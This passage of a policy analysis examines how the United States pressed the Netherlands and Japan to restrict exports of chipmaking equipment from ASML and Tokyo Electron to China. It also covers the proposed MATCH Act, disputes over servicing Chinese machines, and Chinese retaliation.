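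Ricketts also argues that American toolmakers are losing Chinese sales to allied competitors. An investigation led by Representative John Moolenaar found that five leading American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers sold $9.5 billion of equipment to Chinese state-owned enterprises in 2022 and $26.2 billion in 2024. These totals include the American companies' sales, so they can't show how much business those companies lost to the Dutch and Japanese suppliers.

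The servicing rules are better evidence that American suppliers are at a disadvantage. If a Chinese factory knows that an American supplier may have to stop servicing its machines while a Japanese one may keep repairing them, it has good reason to buy from the Japanese supplier even when the American machine is better.

The industry is less enthusiastic than this argument suggests. On 16 October SEMI, the trade association for chip-equipment makers, joined two American business groups in asking Senate leaders to reconsider the export-control amendments, according to amuse on X. The groups warned that technical definitions written into law would become outdated and that rigid restrictions would harm cooperation with allies. Equal rules would stop foreign competitors from gaining at American companies' expense, but American companies would still lose sales if the new restrictions applied to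 them too. Applied Materials, an American toolmaker, earns a larger share of its revenue in China than ASML does.

### The argument that the president would lose room to bargain

Current law directs the president to seek allied controls consistent with American ones "to the extent possible". The MATCH Act would instead require an ally's controls to have the same practical effect as American ones. The House text expressly forbids officials from using the waiver to accept weaker controls.

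An ally might offer to stop servicing the most advanced Chinese factories immediately if it could keep licensing sales to older ones case by case. A president might value an immediate halt at the most important sites more than a wider ban that would take longer to have any effect. Under the bill, the president could accept the offer only if it met the legal test. Giving a similar example, amuse on X objects that the deadline "strengthens one threat and weakens every offer that depends on his discretion".

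The article's best evidence comes from dealings with China. In 2025 the Trump administration suspended for a year a rule that had extended export restrictions from listed Chinese firms to their affiliates. In return, China suspended new controls on rare earths and resumed trade in chips from the Chinese plants of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker. The president could offer this because no law required him to enforce the rule.

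An ally could instead conclude from the same episode that a president who can trade export controls away might reach his own agreement with Beijing six months after the ally angers Chinese customers at his request. Trump has already allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A law would give allies more assurance that American companies would stay under the same restrictions. The House text would expire after five years, however, so ChinaTalk overstates its permanence by calling the resulting controls "almost immutable".

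Staffing could limit what either approach achieves. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, by Emily Benson and Lexi Linafelter, reports that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau has lost many experienced negotiators and cut back its contact with foreign governments. Officials with a 150-day deadline would have little time to agree on detailed technical rules with several countries, some of which might need to change their laws. Benson and Linafelter also think foreign governments may be warier of a mandate from Congress than of an arrangement they had negotiated themselves.

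### The argument that China would replace the machines sooner

ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, argued in October that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing technology. ASML has an interest in saying so, since it expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China. Benson and Linafelter make the same argument and add that fewer exports would later leave the United States with less leverage over China.

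Chinese chipmakers are already shifting to local suppliers. The broker Bernstein estimates that these suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from less than a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026, according to Hindustan Times. In December 2025 China told its chip factories to buy at least half of their equipment domestically, so it would keep developing its own machines whether or not the bill passed. A wider ban would give Chinese chipmakers another reason to accept inferior local machines, but nobody has measured how much time it would save their suppliers.

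Lithography will probably be the hardest part to replace. CSIS estimates that China makes only about 1% of the lithography equipment it needs. In April a Korean newspaper reported that the Chinese toolmaker SMEE claimed to be mass-producing an advanced immersion machine. Van Gerven (2026) notes in *US bill targets ASML’s immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* that the report gave no specifications.

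Even with ASML's older machines, China makes advanced chips inefficiently. Industry insiders estimate that only about 40% of the chips on each wafer work, compared with the usual 80%, so a factory has to process twice as many wafers for the same output. Supporters of a ban can reasonably argue that imposing it now would limit China during the years when AI chips matter most, even if it sped up Chinese replacements in the longer term.

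Stopping repairs could backfire more quickly. A lithography specialist who writes under a pseudonym told Hindustan Times that if ASML had to abandon its machines in China, they would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese lithography company. It could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study their data.

Buyers outside China would also bear the cost. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, an older type common in cars and consumer electronics, and could not expand production without new DUV machines. ChangXin and Yangtze Memory rely heavily on ASML equipment to make memory chips, whose prices rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026, according to CSIS. AI data centres need large amounts of memory, so restrictions meant to protect the American lead in AI could make American data centres more expensive.

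## How the Netherlands was pressed over ASML

ASML is the only company that makes lithography machines using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which chipmakers need to produce the most advanced chips efficiently. It also makes the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, and its only rival in that market, Nikon of Japan, sells far fewer.

Since 2018 American officials have asked the Dutch government to keep more and more kinds of ASML machines out of China. The EU opposed the American aim in the 2018 dispute over SWIFT, but the Dutch government came to share the American aim over ASML and conceded most of what Washington wanted. By late 2026, however, it was campaigning openly against the MATCH Act, a bill that would impose American controls on Dutch exports if the Netherlands did not adopt matching ones.

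### What each side could lose

ASML cannot build its machines without American components. The light source in an EUV machine, for example, comes from Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013. If the United States withheld these parts, ASML could not finish machines for any customer. But the United States would suffer too, because Intel needs ASML's machines and so does TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips. The threat of a complete cut-off was therefore hard to make believable.

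China became a much larger ASML customer while the governments were negotiating. It accounted for about 14% of ASML's total sales in 2022, 26% in 2023 and 36% in 2024, according to the company's annual reports. Press figures differ partly because some count all revenue and others count only machine sales, which exclude repairs and upgrades. China's share of machine sales in 2024 was about 41%.

China's share of ASML's machine sales has since fallen, to 19% in the first quarter of 2026 from 36% in the quarter before, according to The Straits Times' *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales*. Lost Chinese sales would therefore hurt ASML less in 2026 than two years earlier, especially as the company says demand elsewhere has made up for them.

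### One EUV machine, 2018–2019

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to export a $150 million EUV machine to a Chinese customer, which press reports identified as SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. The sale needed a Dutch licence because EUV machines fall under the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate controls on goods with both civilian and military uses.

Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* gives the fullest account of what followed, though it relies mainly on unnamed officials. The Americans first looked for a way to block the sale themselves, but one source said a Commerce Department audit found too little American content in the machine.

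They then pressed the Dutch government, holding at least four rounds of talks. Defense Department officials explained the security risks to their Dutch counterparts, and in June 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to stop the sale. When Rutte visited the White House on 18 July, he received an intelligence report on what might happen if China acquired the technology.

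ASML's licence had expired unused on 30 June, and the government did not issue another within the eight weeks it normally takes to consider a renewal. In January 2020 the foreign ministry was still considering ASML's new application, according to Dutch News' *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China* (2020). The Dutch government had stopped the shipment without formally refusing it, and ASML has never sent an EUV machine to China.

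The American ambassador, Pete Hoekstra, confirmed that his government had made its views "very clear to the Dutch". China's ambassador, Xu Hong, warned that giving in would eventually damage relations between China and the Netherlands. Neither account records an explicit American threat, though the Commerce Department was considering lowering its limit on American content, which might have let it block the sale without Dutch help.

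The Dutch government probably would not have stopped the sale on its own in 2019. It had approved the same sale a year earlier, and IEP Bocconi's *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip* notes that in 2018 Rutte gave Huawei an award for contributing to the Dutch economy. It is less certain why his government changed its position. The intelligence report could have persuaded Rutte that the machine was dangerous, in which case he was not simply yielding to pressure.

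### The Dutch rule of 2023

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China without first getting the Netherlands and Japan to do the same. Clete Willems, a trade lawyer, told a House committee the following February that the rule's release had been poorly coordinated. According to WorldECR's *US must work closer with allies over semiconductor exports rules*, he said Dutch and Japanese companies had suggested the rule would help their business in China, while American companies expected substantial harm. The Biden administration therefore had both commercial and military reasons to press its allies.

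The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, at first told parliament that the Netherlands would make its own decision and defend its economic interests, the South China Morning Post reported. In January 2023 American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an understanding in Washington but did not publish its terms. It is therefore unclear whether the United States offered anything in return or threatened a penalty.

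Schreinemacher announced new controls on 8 March. In her letter to parliament, the Government of the Netherlands' *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023), she wrote that technological developments and the geopolitical context had made them necessary for national and international security. According to the National Law Review, the announcement followed months of talks in which American officials sought restrictions similar to their own.

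The rule took effect on 1 September 2023. It required a licence to export the specified equipment outside the European Union (Baker McKenzie, 2023). ASML's more advanced immersion machines, from the NXT:2000i upwards, needed a licence. The government left some older DUV machines unrestricted, applied the rule to every non-EU country instead of naming China, and kept the power to approve individual sales.

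ASML expected the concession to have no effect on its 2023 sales forecast, according to the Dutch technology magazine Computable. Within days of the Dutch rule's publication, China announced export controls on gallium and germanium, two minerals used in chipmaking. A legal briefing on Mondaq describes these controls as a possible response to the rule, but China did not limit them to the Netherlands.

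### Older machines and repairs

The United States did not accept the Dutch exemption for older machines. In October 2023 it claimed authority over some sales of two older models, the 1970i and 1980i, because they contained American parts. Dutch MPs asked what this meant for national sovereignty, and ASML struggled to get licences from both governments, according to tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*.

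American officials also wanted to stop shipments that Dutch law still allowed. ASML had licences to export three advanced DUV machines until January 2024. Capital Brief's *US pressured chip equipment provider to halt China exports* reports, citing unnamed sources, that ASML cancelled some of these shipments at the officials' request. In late 2023 the Dutch government also partly revoked a licence for two DUV models.

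Fortune (2024) reported that in April 2024 the Biden administration was urging the Netherlands to make companies stop servicing sensitive machines that Chinese customers had bought before the Dutch controls took full effect. That July, American officials reportedly told the Dutch and Japanese governments that the United States might apply the foreign direct product rule to both countries' machines if the two governments did not tighten controls.

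The Dutch government has not imposed the general repair ban that Washington wanted. ChinaTalk has reported that two years later ASML could still service Chinese factories that American toolmakers had to avoid. Over several years of American pressure, the Dutch government resisted mainly on repairs, and the MATCH Act is partly an attempt to end that exception.

The government gave way on the two older machines. On 6 September 2024 the trade minister, Reinette Klever, announced that exporters would need Dutch licences for them. The Star's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* (2024) reports that the Dutch rules copied American wording in the relevant passages. The Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) stresses that officials would consider each application separately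 and that the measure was not an export ban.

In return, the Dutch government got back the authority to license the machines. Techzine's *Dutch government ‘harmonizes’ ASML restrictions with US* describes the rules as unchanged but under a different regulator.

The Netherlands extended its controls again from 1 April 2025, to measuring and inspection equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Netherlands tightens export controls on sanctioned semiconductor equipment* reports that this extension also closely followed American policy, and that it moved licensing from American to Dutch officials. The extension came a few months after the United States widened its own rules while exempting allies with equivalent controls.

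### Whether the Dutch government was convinced

Dutch ministers have consistently presented these controls as their own security policy. When the Dutch government announced the 2023 rule in *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023), it argued that chips made with the equipment could be important for advanced weapons and that the country had an "extra responsibility" because of its leading position in the field. According to Computable, the government also wanted to avoid depending too heavily on China and to protect the Dutch lead in chipmaking technology.

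The official reasons are weaker evidence of the government's motives than they seem. EU law lets a member state control equipment not on the common EU list only for reasons of public security or human rights. The explanatory note to the 2023 order accordingly refers to a risk to public security (Staatscourant, 2023). A government acting purely to please Washington would have had to give the same reason.

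Warnings from the Dutch intelligence services are better evidence that the concern was genuine. In April 2023 the civilian service, the AIVD, called China the greatest threat to Dutch economic security. A year later the military service, the MIVD, warned that Chinese spies were targeting the country's semiconductor industry to strengthen China's armed forces. These warnings were about Chinese espionage and did not show that ASML should stop selling particular machines. They also came after the March 2023 announcement, although ministers may have heard similar warnings privately before then.

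New technical evidence could also have changed ministers' minds. SMIC had shown that it could make advanced chips on DUV machines by printing each layer in several passes. Two days before the September 2024 announcement, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that Chinese companies would be able to make chips more advanced than the American limits allowed, though too inefficiently to be profitable. Klever therefore had a factual basis for saying that technological progress had made exports riskier.

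The timing still suggests American influence. The Dutch government restricted the more advanced DUV machines only after months of talks with American officials, and it restricted the two older models only after the United States had done so. In January 2025, Prime Minister Dick Schoof acknowledged that the Biden administration had "pushed very hard" but said that the two countries were "aligned" on China (Bloomberg, *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says*, 2025).

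The Dutch government's record on repairs supports him on both points. If it had been afraid to refuse the United States anything, it would probably have banned repairs in 2024. It did not, so its agreement to restrict sales was probably at least partly sincere. American pressure seems to have determined when the Netherlands acted and which machines it restricted, while shared concern about Chinese military technology made those concessions easier to accept.

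### Nexperia under pressure from two sides

In 2025 the Dutch government faced pressure from Washington and Beijing over another company, Nexperia. Nexperia is based in Nijmegen and belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech. It makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use in very large numbers. The United States had put Wingtech on an export-restriction list in December 2024, and Nexperia feared that the restrictions would soon apply to it too.

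In June 2025, American officials discussed a possible exemption for Nexperia with the Dutch foreign ministry. According to notes of the meeting that an Amsterdam court later published, the Americans said the company would almost certainly have to replace its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng. On 29 September, the United States extended its restrictions to Nexperia and other companies at least half-owned by listed firms.

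The next day the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law, to give himself the power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. He said he feared that the company would move vital knowledge and production out of Europe. In a separate case brought by Nexperia's European managers, the court suspended Zhang and placed nearly all the shares under independent control.

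Karremans denied that the United States had influenced him, and his fears about lost production may have been justified. The managers' complaints also gave the court an independent reason to act. But the American officials had made Zhang's removal a likely condition for an exemption, and Dutch institutions removed him within four months. The condition gave the Dutch a strong incentive to remove him, though this does not establish that the Americans forced the decision.

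China retaliated on 4 October by blocking exports of Nexperia products. A factory in Dongguan packaged about 70% of the company's chips, so European plants could produce the silicon wafers but could not quickly turn most of them into finished chips. Carmakers warned of shortages, and Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico.

After President Trump and President Xi Jinping met at the end of October, China allowed exports to resume as part of the deal that suspended the American ownership rule. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, about seven weeks after issuing it, calling this a gesture of goodwill. The court's suspension of Zhang remained in force.

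Beijing had more leverage over Nexperia than over ASML because it could stop most of Nexperia's output from reaching customers. The Dutch government kept its ASML controls when China restricted the two minerals in 2023, but it suspended the Nexperia order after a much more immediate disruption. Washington and Beijing also settled part of the dispute between themselves, which left the Netherlands exposed to decisions it had little say in.

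### The Dutch campaign against the MATCH Act

The Dutch government could previously present its export controls as voluntary, even when it adopted them under pressure. The MATCH Act would make that much harder because it would publicly set a deadline and a penalty. In written answers to an MP on 12 May 2026, the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, objected mainly to American law applying to Dutch exports. He accepted the general security concern but wanted to keep a "surgical" approach, deciding each application separately (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, 2026, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*).

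IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, estimated that a complete repair ban could reduce revenue by 14–15% and operating income by 16–17%, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Based on ASML's 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion, the revenue loss would be between €4.6 billion and €4.9 billion. ASML has an interest in emphasising these losses, but they help explain why the government has defended repairs for so long.

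Repairs may also matter more to China than another year of purchases. According to IO+, Chinese memory-chip makers have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, but without ASML's maintenance the share of usable chips would start to fall within 12 to 18 months. MPs twice asked Sjoerdsma whether a ban could force ASML to break service contracts, but he gave no opinion on the legal risk.

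The American government was still questioning whether ASML had obeyed the first restriction. In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company's executives that an EUV machine might be operating in China. Dutch News' *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (2026) reports that he and other officials published no evidence. ASML replied that it had never sent one there and pointed out that each machine weighs about 180 tonnes and needs constant servicing.

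The accusation illustrates the assurance problem that Pauly describes. The Dutch government had kept EUV machines out of China for seven years, but ASML still faced suspicion and demands for wider controls.

Sjoerdsma took the unusual step of lobbying Congress in person on 23 June, and also met Lutnick. He told an interviewer that controls on sensitive technology were "something that must happen on a voluntary basis." He, the prime minister and the foreign minister had already raised the bill that spring while accompanying the king and queen on a visit to the United States, but neither those talks nor the June meetings stopped it.

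The Dutch government's language became stronger as the bill advanced. On 18 November, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the government considered the bill's reach unacceptable between partners. On 26 November, Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands would not let others dictate its policies. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that his main priority was getting the measure removed from the defence bill. Xinhua is a Chinese state news agency and has reason to highlight disputes between Western allies, but its account of the Dutch position is consistent with the minister's answers.

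After MPs passed a motion with broad support, parliament's foreign trade committee then wrote directly to Congress, asking it not to adopt the bill in its current form. The MPs warned that the bill would replace partnership with coercion, according to Omroep Brabant's *Kamer schrijft opvallende brief aan collega's in Washington over ASML*. They also argued that the bill would speed up China's efforts to make its own equipment and weaken trust among democratic allies, according to a summary of Handelsblatt's *Chipkonzern*. The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) called the intervention unusually coordinated.

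### European support and Chinese pressure

The Dutch government wanted the rest of the EU to treat the bill as a European problem. On 30 November the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said he had expressed "serious concerns" to the American trade representative and that allies should agree on controls together. Two days later President Emmanuel Macron of France called for solidarity with any member state under economic pressure, and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" and said he would raise it at the G20 summit in Miami. *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense*, an article in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, collects these statements.

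CSIS points out that EU member states still make and enforce their own export controls, so even with European support, the Dutch government rather than the EU would grant or refuse ASML's export licences. This role and the country's reliance on critical imports from China leave the Netherlands particularly exposed to Chinese retaliation.

China has prepared a legal basis for punishing companies that comply. It has issued a decree against foreign laws that apply abroad and that it considers unlawful. In answers to parliament on 15 June, Sjoerdsma (2026) explained that the decree allows countermeasures, and that China had announced a list of foreign organisations and individuals that help carry out such laws. ASML could end up on that list if it stopped repairing Chinese machines because of the MATCH Act. Sjoerdsma declined to speculate about what China would do.

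China has also courted the Dutch government. When Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen visited Beijing on 25 November, he told reporters that his government was working to stop the bill, and the two countries reaffirmed the importance of their talks on export controls. These contacts may help the Netherlands reduce the risk of retaliation, but they could make American officials more suspicious of its motives.

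### What the Dutch could do if the bill passed

The Dutch government could ask the Trump administration not to enforce the law, or at least to delay enforcing it. The Senate text leaves more room for this than the House text because its penalty is less automatic. But the Dutch would then depend on an American president who could later change his mind or ask for something in return.

The EU could instead add the MATCH Act to its Blocking Statute, which would forbid European companies from complying with it. In June, Sjoerdsma told parliament that European law offered several ways to limit the effects of foreign laws, but he would not say which he might use. By late November he was saying a joint European response would be important if the bill passed. The French trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, said all EU instruments remained available, though France would not "react impulsively".

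A blocking order would put ASML in a worse position than SWIFT was in 2018. ASML promised in 2023 to follow Dutch, EU and American export rules, and it could not keep that promise if the EU forbade what American law required. If it obeyed the EU, it would risk losing American parts it needs for machines sold worldwide. The order could still help the Dutch government in negotiations, but only if American officials believed the EU would enforce it against Europe's most valuable company.

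## How Japan was pressed over Tokyo Electron

Tokyo Electron is Japan's largest maker of chipmaking equipment. Japan restricted exports of its advanced machines in 2023, after the same talks with Washington that led to the Dutch controls on ASML. The Japanese rules covered more kinds of equipment than the Dutch ones and took effect sooner, but the Japanese government denied that it was following the United States. The government has since resisted an American demand to stop repairs in China, and has said much less about the dispute than the Dutch have.

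### What Japanese toolmakers sell, and to whom

Before a lithography machine can print a pattern on a silicon wafer, another machine must coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical called resist. After printing, the resist must be developed, much like photographic film. Japanese companies dominate the equipment for coating and developing, and Tokyo Electron leads them. It also makes machines that deposit thin films on the wafer or etch material away, competing with the American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research. Screen Holdings specialises in wafer-cleaning machines, and Nikon and Canon make lithography machines.

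Japan had 26% of the world market for chipmaking equipment in 2022, second only to the United States, according to Domino Theory. The Japan Times (2023) noted that Japanese firms, though less famous than their American and Dutch counterparts, controlled several steps that could serve as chokepoints against China.

These firms depend heavily on Chinese customers. Fortune (2025) put China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales at roughly 40% and reported that the company's stock fell 18% after it cut its forecast, partly because of a lull in Chinese demand. The dependence has since lessened. TrendForce (2026), a market research firm citing a Nikkei report, reported that the combined Chinese sales of Tokyo Electron, Screen and Kokusai Electric had fallen by nearly 20% in a year as Chinese suppliers gained ground. China made up 42% of Tokyo Electron's sales in fiscal 2024, and TrendForce reported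 that this would probably drop to about 35% in fiscal 2025, though the share remains higher than ASML's.

### The Toshiba Machine affair

Japan had faced American anger over machine exports before. In 1987 it emerged that Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba, had sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and Toshiba's chairman and president resigned the day after the Senate voted to ban the company's products. Japan stiffened the penalties in its export law that year, but Congress still passed sanctions in 1988 that shut Toshiba Machine out of the American market for three years and barred its parent from federal contracts. The sale had broken Japanese law, so the United States was demanding better enforcement of a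 rule that Japan accepted, whereas in 2022 it wanted Japan to forbid sales that were legal.

### Why Washington needed Japan after October 2022

The American rules of October 2022 singled out 11 types of equipment used only for advanced chips. American firms supplied all of them, and no foreign company made a substitute. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* explains that this advantage might not have lasted, because Japanese and Dutch firms had the skills to make similar machines. They had seen little profit in competing with the Americans, but the new rules could have changed that by removing American firms from the Chinese market.

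Suppose a rival to an American etching machine would cost $2 billion to develop. If it had to compete with the American machine everywhere, it might earn $1.5 billion, and nobody would build it. If Chinese factories could no longer buy the American machine, the rival might earn $3 billion in China, and its maker might then use the money to compete elsewhere. American toolmakers would face a stronger competitor in their remaining markets.

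CSIS judged that China would probably have needed decades to replace the American equipment on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Japanese or Dutch help. Washington therefore wanted its allies to promise not to supply substitutes, and to withhold their own advanced lithography machines. People who knew the terms told CSIS that the eventual deal included both.

In October the United States acted without its allies, partly to show that it would bear the costs first. In December it added the Chinese lithography company SMEE to its export-restriction list, which made it harder for SMEE to buy foreign components. CSIS thinks this probably helped win over Japan and the Netherlands, whose toolmakers had reason to worry that a Chinese company would replace them.

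### The agreement and the rules of 2023

Some Japanese politicians did not oppose restrictions. In January 2023 Akira Amari, a former trade minister, argued that the restrictions had to be carefully calibrated to avoid a complete economic break with China, according to The Japan Times (2023). He also wanted ¥10 trillion ($78 billion) of public and private investment to revive Japan's own chip industry.

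The three governments reached their understanding at the end of that month and kept the terms secret, probably to reduce the risk of Chinese retaliation. On 14 February the trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, told reporters that Japan had not decided to tighten its controls, according to a transcript from his own department, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023). One reporter put China's share of Japanese equipment sales at 33% and recalled how an American trade agreement had hurt Japan's chip industry in the 1980s. Nishimura's statement may have been literally correct, because officials were still working out the details, but it gave no hint of how far the talks had gone.

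On 31 March the ministry proposed to require licences for 23 types of equipment. BBC's *US-China chip war* reports that the ministry's statement mentioned neither China nor the United States, and described Japan as "fulfilling our responsibility as a technological nation". Four days later Nishimura said that Japan did not intend to "follow suit with the United States", had no particular country in mind, and was not banning exports. Companies could still sell the machines if there was no risk of military use, he said in another METI transcript.

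The Japanese law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune told clients that the United States had asked Japan and the Netherlands for restrictions similar to its own, and that both had then tightened their rules. Nishimura had good reason to deny this whether or not it was true, because admitting it would have annoyed Beijing and embarrassed his government at home.

The ministry used the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949, which Japan had toughened after the Toshiba affair. It took public comments until 29 April, issued the final rules on 23 May and brought them into force on 23 July. Of the 23 items, 11 were for film deposition, four for lithography, three each for cleaning and etching, and one each for heat treatment and inspection, according to IEA's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors* (2024). The rules affected about ten Japanese suppliers, according to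 press reports collected by DIGITIMES.

The licensing requirement covers every destination, but Hogan Lovells' *Japan's New Chip Equipment Export Rules Take Effect* notes that exporters can use a simpler procedure for 42 countries and territories, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. Japan based that list on the Wassenaar Arrangement, to which China does not belong. The ministry could therefore scrutinise Chinese orders more closely without naming China as a target.

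This approach also left the ministry more freedom than American officials had under their own rules. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* cites a report that Japan would not refuse licences by default. The allied controls did not blacklist Chinese chipmakers, restrict the tools needed to make chipmaking equipment, or stop Japanese or Dutch citizens from helping advanced Chinese factories.

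Japan also lacked an equivalent of the American foreign direct product rule, so companies could avoid its export controls by producing abroad. After Japan restricted exports of certain chemicals to South Korea in 2019, Japanese firms moved production of them to their Korean subsidiaries, according to a World Bank analysis that CSIS cites.

### The demands of 2024

By 2024 the United States wanted Japan to stop Tokyo Electron from repairing restricted machines that Chinese factories already owned. It was also preparing controls on more tools, advanced memory chips and particular Chinese companies, and wanted Japan to match them. *China promises retaliation if Japan expands its chip export controls* (Leonard, Hawkins and Mochizuki, 2024) describes both sets of talks, mostly from unnamed sources.

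American toolmakers and their supporters in Congress were pushing the administration to apply more pressure. Two California Democrats, Representative Zoe Lofgren and Senator Alex Padilla, complained that rules binding only American firms were hurting them. They urged officials to use "all forms of leverage available" and said they would support tariffs on allied chipmaking tools if necessary. The House committee on competition with China wrote to Japan's ambassador to ask for tighter controls.

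The administration said it preferred diplomacy but kept the threat of the foreign direct product rule in reserve. Senior American officials also worked with Japan on a plan to secure critical minerals in case China cut off supplies. In the inequality used earlier, the threat increased the harm Japan could expect from refusing, and the minerals plan reduced the harm it could expect from complying. The administration would have had less need to offer the plan if it had expected the threat alone to work.

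In December 2024 Washington exempted Japan and the Netherlands from its new equipment rules. Japan had not imposed the repair ban Washington wanted, but Washington accepted this, at least for the time being.

Japan may have resisted partly because its law made a repair ban difficult. CSIS found that Japan controlled services only when they might contribute to weapons of mass destruction, and that it did not share the American view that making advanced chips could count as such a contribution. Japan's fear of China was probably at least as important.

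### China's pressure on Japan

China objected as soon as Japan issued its rules, but Japan kept them. Export Compliance Daily's *China Takes Issue With Japan's Semiconductor Export Controls* (2023) reports that China's commerce ministry called the rules an abuse of export controls and demanded their immediate withdrawal.

The threats became more serious in 2024. Leonard and colleagues report that senior Chinese officials repeatedly warned their Japanese counterparts of severe economic retaliation if Japan further restricted the sale or repair of chipmaking machines. Toyota privately told the Japanese government that China might withhold minerals needed to build cars. Toyota's opinion carried weight because it was one of the country's most important companies and had invested in a new Taiwanese-run chip plant in Japan. The dispute over chipmaking tools could therefore harm the car industry,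 which was much larger and had no part in it.

Japan had reason to take this seriously. It had invested in mines and processing plants elsewhere since China withheld its rare earths in 2010, but in 2024 it still bought 63% of its imported rare earth metals from China, according to CSIS's *China's Rare Earth Campaign Against Japan*. When China restricted seven rare earths in April 2025 in response to American tariffs, the Japanese carmaker Suzuki suspended production of its Swift model.

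China then began to target Japan directly, but over Taiwan. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that an attack on the island could threaten Japan's survival and justify a military response. China imposed several measures the following year:

- On 6 January it prohibited exports to Japan of any civilian item that could also strengthen the Japanese military, a category broad enough to include rare earths, gallium, germanium and magnets.
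- In June it placed 20 Japanese organisations on its export control list and another 20 on a watchlist, according to Hsiao (2026), in *China adds 40 Japanese entities to export control and watch lists*.
- On 8 September it began to demand deposits of up to 99.2% from importers of Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas used to lay thin films on chips. At the top rate, a Chinese buyer of $100,000 worth would have to leave $99,200 with customs.

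China said it took the last measure because Japanese prices were unfairly low. ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports* (2026) reports that Japan protested and promised to "respond appropriately".

China did not announce any of these measures as punishment for Japan's chip controls, so they are not evidence that it carried out its 2024 threats, though they show that Toyota's fear was realistic. They may also have weakened China's leverage over Japan's next decision, because Japan has less to gain from letting its toolmakers continue repairs if it expects to lose mineral supplies over Taiwan anyway. But China could still tighten its restrictions, and a new dispute over chips would give it a reason to do so.

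### Japan and the MATCH Act

The MATCH Act would affect Tokyo Electron mainly through its limits on repairs and on sales to advanced Chinese factories. Nikon would also face restrictions on its immersion lithography machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

Japan does not appear to have campaigned openly against the bill. A December 2026 Hindustan Times report on Dutch and European opposition described no similar Japanese appeal. Japan may still not accept the bill. Benson and Linafelter, writing for CSIS, say that Japan and the Netherlands have both taken significant and often discreet steps to restrict their toolmakers while trying to limit Chinese retaliation. They add that President Trump's recent remarks about Japan have made closer cooperation less popular there.

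They also claim that neither country can control equipment outside the Wassenaar lists by itself, but both did so in 2023. Japan's rule took effect 114 days after it was proposed, which suggests that Japan could add machines to its list within the 150 days the Senate bill allows. A repair ban could take longer if it required new legal powers.

### Japan and the Netherlands compared

Japan depends more directly on American protection than the Netherlands does. It hosts more American troops than any other foreign country and relies on the United States to help defend it against China and North Korea. The Netherlands has many other allies in NATO, though its officials also linked American requests to their country's security. A Dutch defence ministry memo of October 2020 called the United States "our most important strategic security partner" and noted the emphatic American request to withhold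 ASML's best machines, according to CSIS (2025).

Japanese ministers would have thought of the American troops in Japan even if American officials never mentioned them. But a threat to withdraw protection would have been hard to believe, because those troops also serve Washington's own strategy against China. Japan also had its own security motive. Chinese forces operate close to its islands, so it had more reason than the Netherlands to fear that advanced chips might strengthen them.

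The Dutch have resisted much more publicly than Japan. Their trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said "The US is not the boss of Veldhoven", the town where ASML has its headquarters. Yet Japan has conceded no more than the Netherlands on repairs, so a government's public complaints are a poor measure of how firmly it will refuse.

Japan announced its rules three weeks after the Netherlands did, but they took effect 40 days before the Dutch ones. Both countries moved slowly enough for Chinese factories to stock up. Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, and most came from the Netherlands and Japan.

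Washington negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese governments together, and each had less to lose if the other agreed, so their decisions should not count as two independent successes for American pressure. If only one country had restricted immersion lithography, the other's toolmaker (ASML in the Netherlands, Nikon in Japan) could have pursued its rival's Chinese customers. A government facing the same demand alone would have had a stronger commercial reason to refuse.

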